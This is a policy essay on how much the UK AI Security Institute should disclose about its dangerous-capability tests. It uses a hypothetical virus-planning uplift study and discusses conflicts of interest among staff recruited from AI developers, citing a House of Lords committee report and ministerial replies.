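Suppose AISI asks 80 biology students to write a plan for growing a dangerous virus. Half use an unreleased model and half have only the internet. Experts judge that 14 of the 40 students with the model wrote a workable plan, as did 5 of the other 40. AISI concludes that the model gives real help. The table shows what AISI and the government could tell five audiences.

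| Audience | What it could learn | What it could then check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The result and the model's harmful answers, but not questions AISI wants to use again | Whether the model repeats the behaviour and whether a fix works |
| Ministers | The result, how sure AISI is, and the planned release date | The developer's account against AISI's |
| A cleared committee | All of that, plus AISI's advice to ministers and the date of each step | Whether the developer and ministers acted, and how fast |
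| Cleared researchers | The design of the test and a sample of the students' plans | Whether the "workable" plans would have worked |
| The public | After the fix, the model's name, the verdict and the dates of the warning and the retest | Whether AISI did the retest it had promised, and whether the system card agrees |

The experts might, for example, have been too generous, so that only seven of the 14 plans would really have worked. A difference of seven to five could easily be chance, and the finding would no longer hold. The committee would probably never notice the error. The researchers or the developer might, but people would suspect the developer of making excuses.

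Alternatively, the finding could be right, but the developer could release the model with a filter that is easy to bypass. The researchers wouldn't know, because they saw only the original test, but the committee would if it asked for the retest. If a minister withheld the warning because the developer was about to announce a large investment in Britain, the developer would have little reason to complain, and the committee would again be the only one of the five likely to object.

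The worst case is that a developer releases the model without any fix. Naming the model would tell terrorists which one to use, but saying nothing would leave everyone else unprepared. Ministers could give advice without naming it. For cyber-attacks, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have published joint guidance on preparing defences for frontier AI, as a minister told the Lords in June 2026. If the danger were a virus, the government could ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully. The committee could demand to know why the model was on sale, but neither it nor AISI could take it off the market.

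### Testers who used to work for the developers

When findings are secret, outsiders have to rely more on the people who handle them, and many of those people come from the industry. Jade Leung used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. Hiring from the industry is partly unavoidable, because few other people know how to test a frontier model. Former employees may also know better than anyone where a company cuts corners.

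The risk is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, warned that this could happen without any lobbying if officials lack technical knowledge and rely on a small circle of industry experts. It called the danger "real and growing". Its proposed safeguards included more technical training for officials, systematic outside criticism of policies, and public consultation on proposed technical standards.

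The committee used Ian Hogarth as an example. Before he became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, he and his investment platform had put money into AI companies in the field he would lead on. The government announced that he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, but set no deadline for confirming publicly that he had done so. Members questioned Hogarth in public and the department's top official in private. That November the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was still discussing the matter with the official, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

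In its report, the committee said it was reassured by how seriously the government treated such conflicts of interest, and it did not suggest that Hogarth's investments had affected policy. But it recommended that the government publish the types of safeguard it arranges for people in senior AI roles, and confirm within six months of an appointment that the safeguards are in place. For Hogarth, that confirmation would have been due in December 2023.

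Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, replied that everyone joining AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, and that the department dealt with them under an agreed process. She did not take up the six-month statement. Stowell (2024) wrote back that she was disappointed and that safeguards had to "go beyond declaring interests". Computer Weekly covered the exchange in *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. Donelan offered no new safeguards when she answered two weeks later. She said that the government had brought in experts "without compromising our impartiality", and that AISI was not a regulator and would not decide regulation.

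She had a point about regulation, since AISI does not issue licences. But AISI decides which flaws are serious and which results to publish, and a developer would gain from favourable decisions. Her first reply also concerned people joining AISI, but the risk is at least as great when people leave. A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may test its model less strictly, and has no shares to declare. Civil service rules let departments put conditions on a former official's new job, for up to two years in senior cases. A long ban would deter good recruits, who can already earn far more in industry.

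A more practical rule would bar people from signing off tests of a company they recently worked for, hold shares in or are negotiating a job with. AISI may already do this. It could publish the rule and how often it was applied each year without revealing anything useful to terrorists.

### Protection or cover

The strongest case for secrecy assumes that a determined attacker reads everything AISI publishes. If AISI published dangerous instructions by mistake, it could not take them back. An attacker could also combine facts that are harmless on their own. If AISI normally released its verdicts after 90 days and one was late, the attacker would know which model to try. Developers could also stop giving AISI access to their models, and a secret test that leads to a fix protects people better than an open testing programme with no models to test. On this view, outsiders who demand more disclosure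 are asking AISI to take real risks so that they can feel better informed.

An ineffective institute would also announce that it had tested over 30 models and that its work had led to changes, even if its tests missed half the dangers or developers ignored its advice. Secrecy can also hide a failure from the institute itself, because fewer people can point it out.

Publishing retest dates or staff conflicts of interest would give attackers little help. A late verdict is a harder problem because the delay could suggest that a model has an unfixed weakness. AISI could make delays less revealing by releasing verdicts in batches twice a year and holding back a few at random.

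At present, mostly AISI and ministers decide which facts are too dangerous to publish, and they would also be embarrassed by a bad result. When an intelligence agency wants to cut a passage from an ISC report, it has to show the committee how publication would do damage. If the committee disagrees and the agency insists, the head of the agency has to argue the case in person. AISI has never had to justify withholding its biology results in this way.
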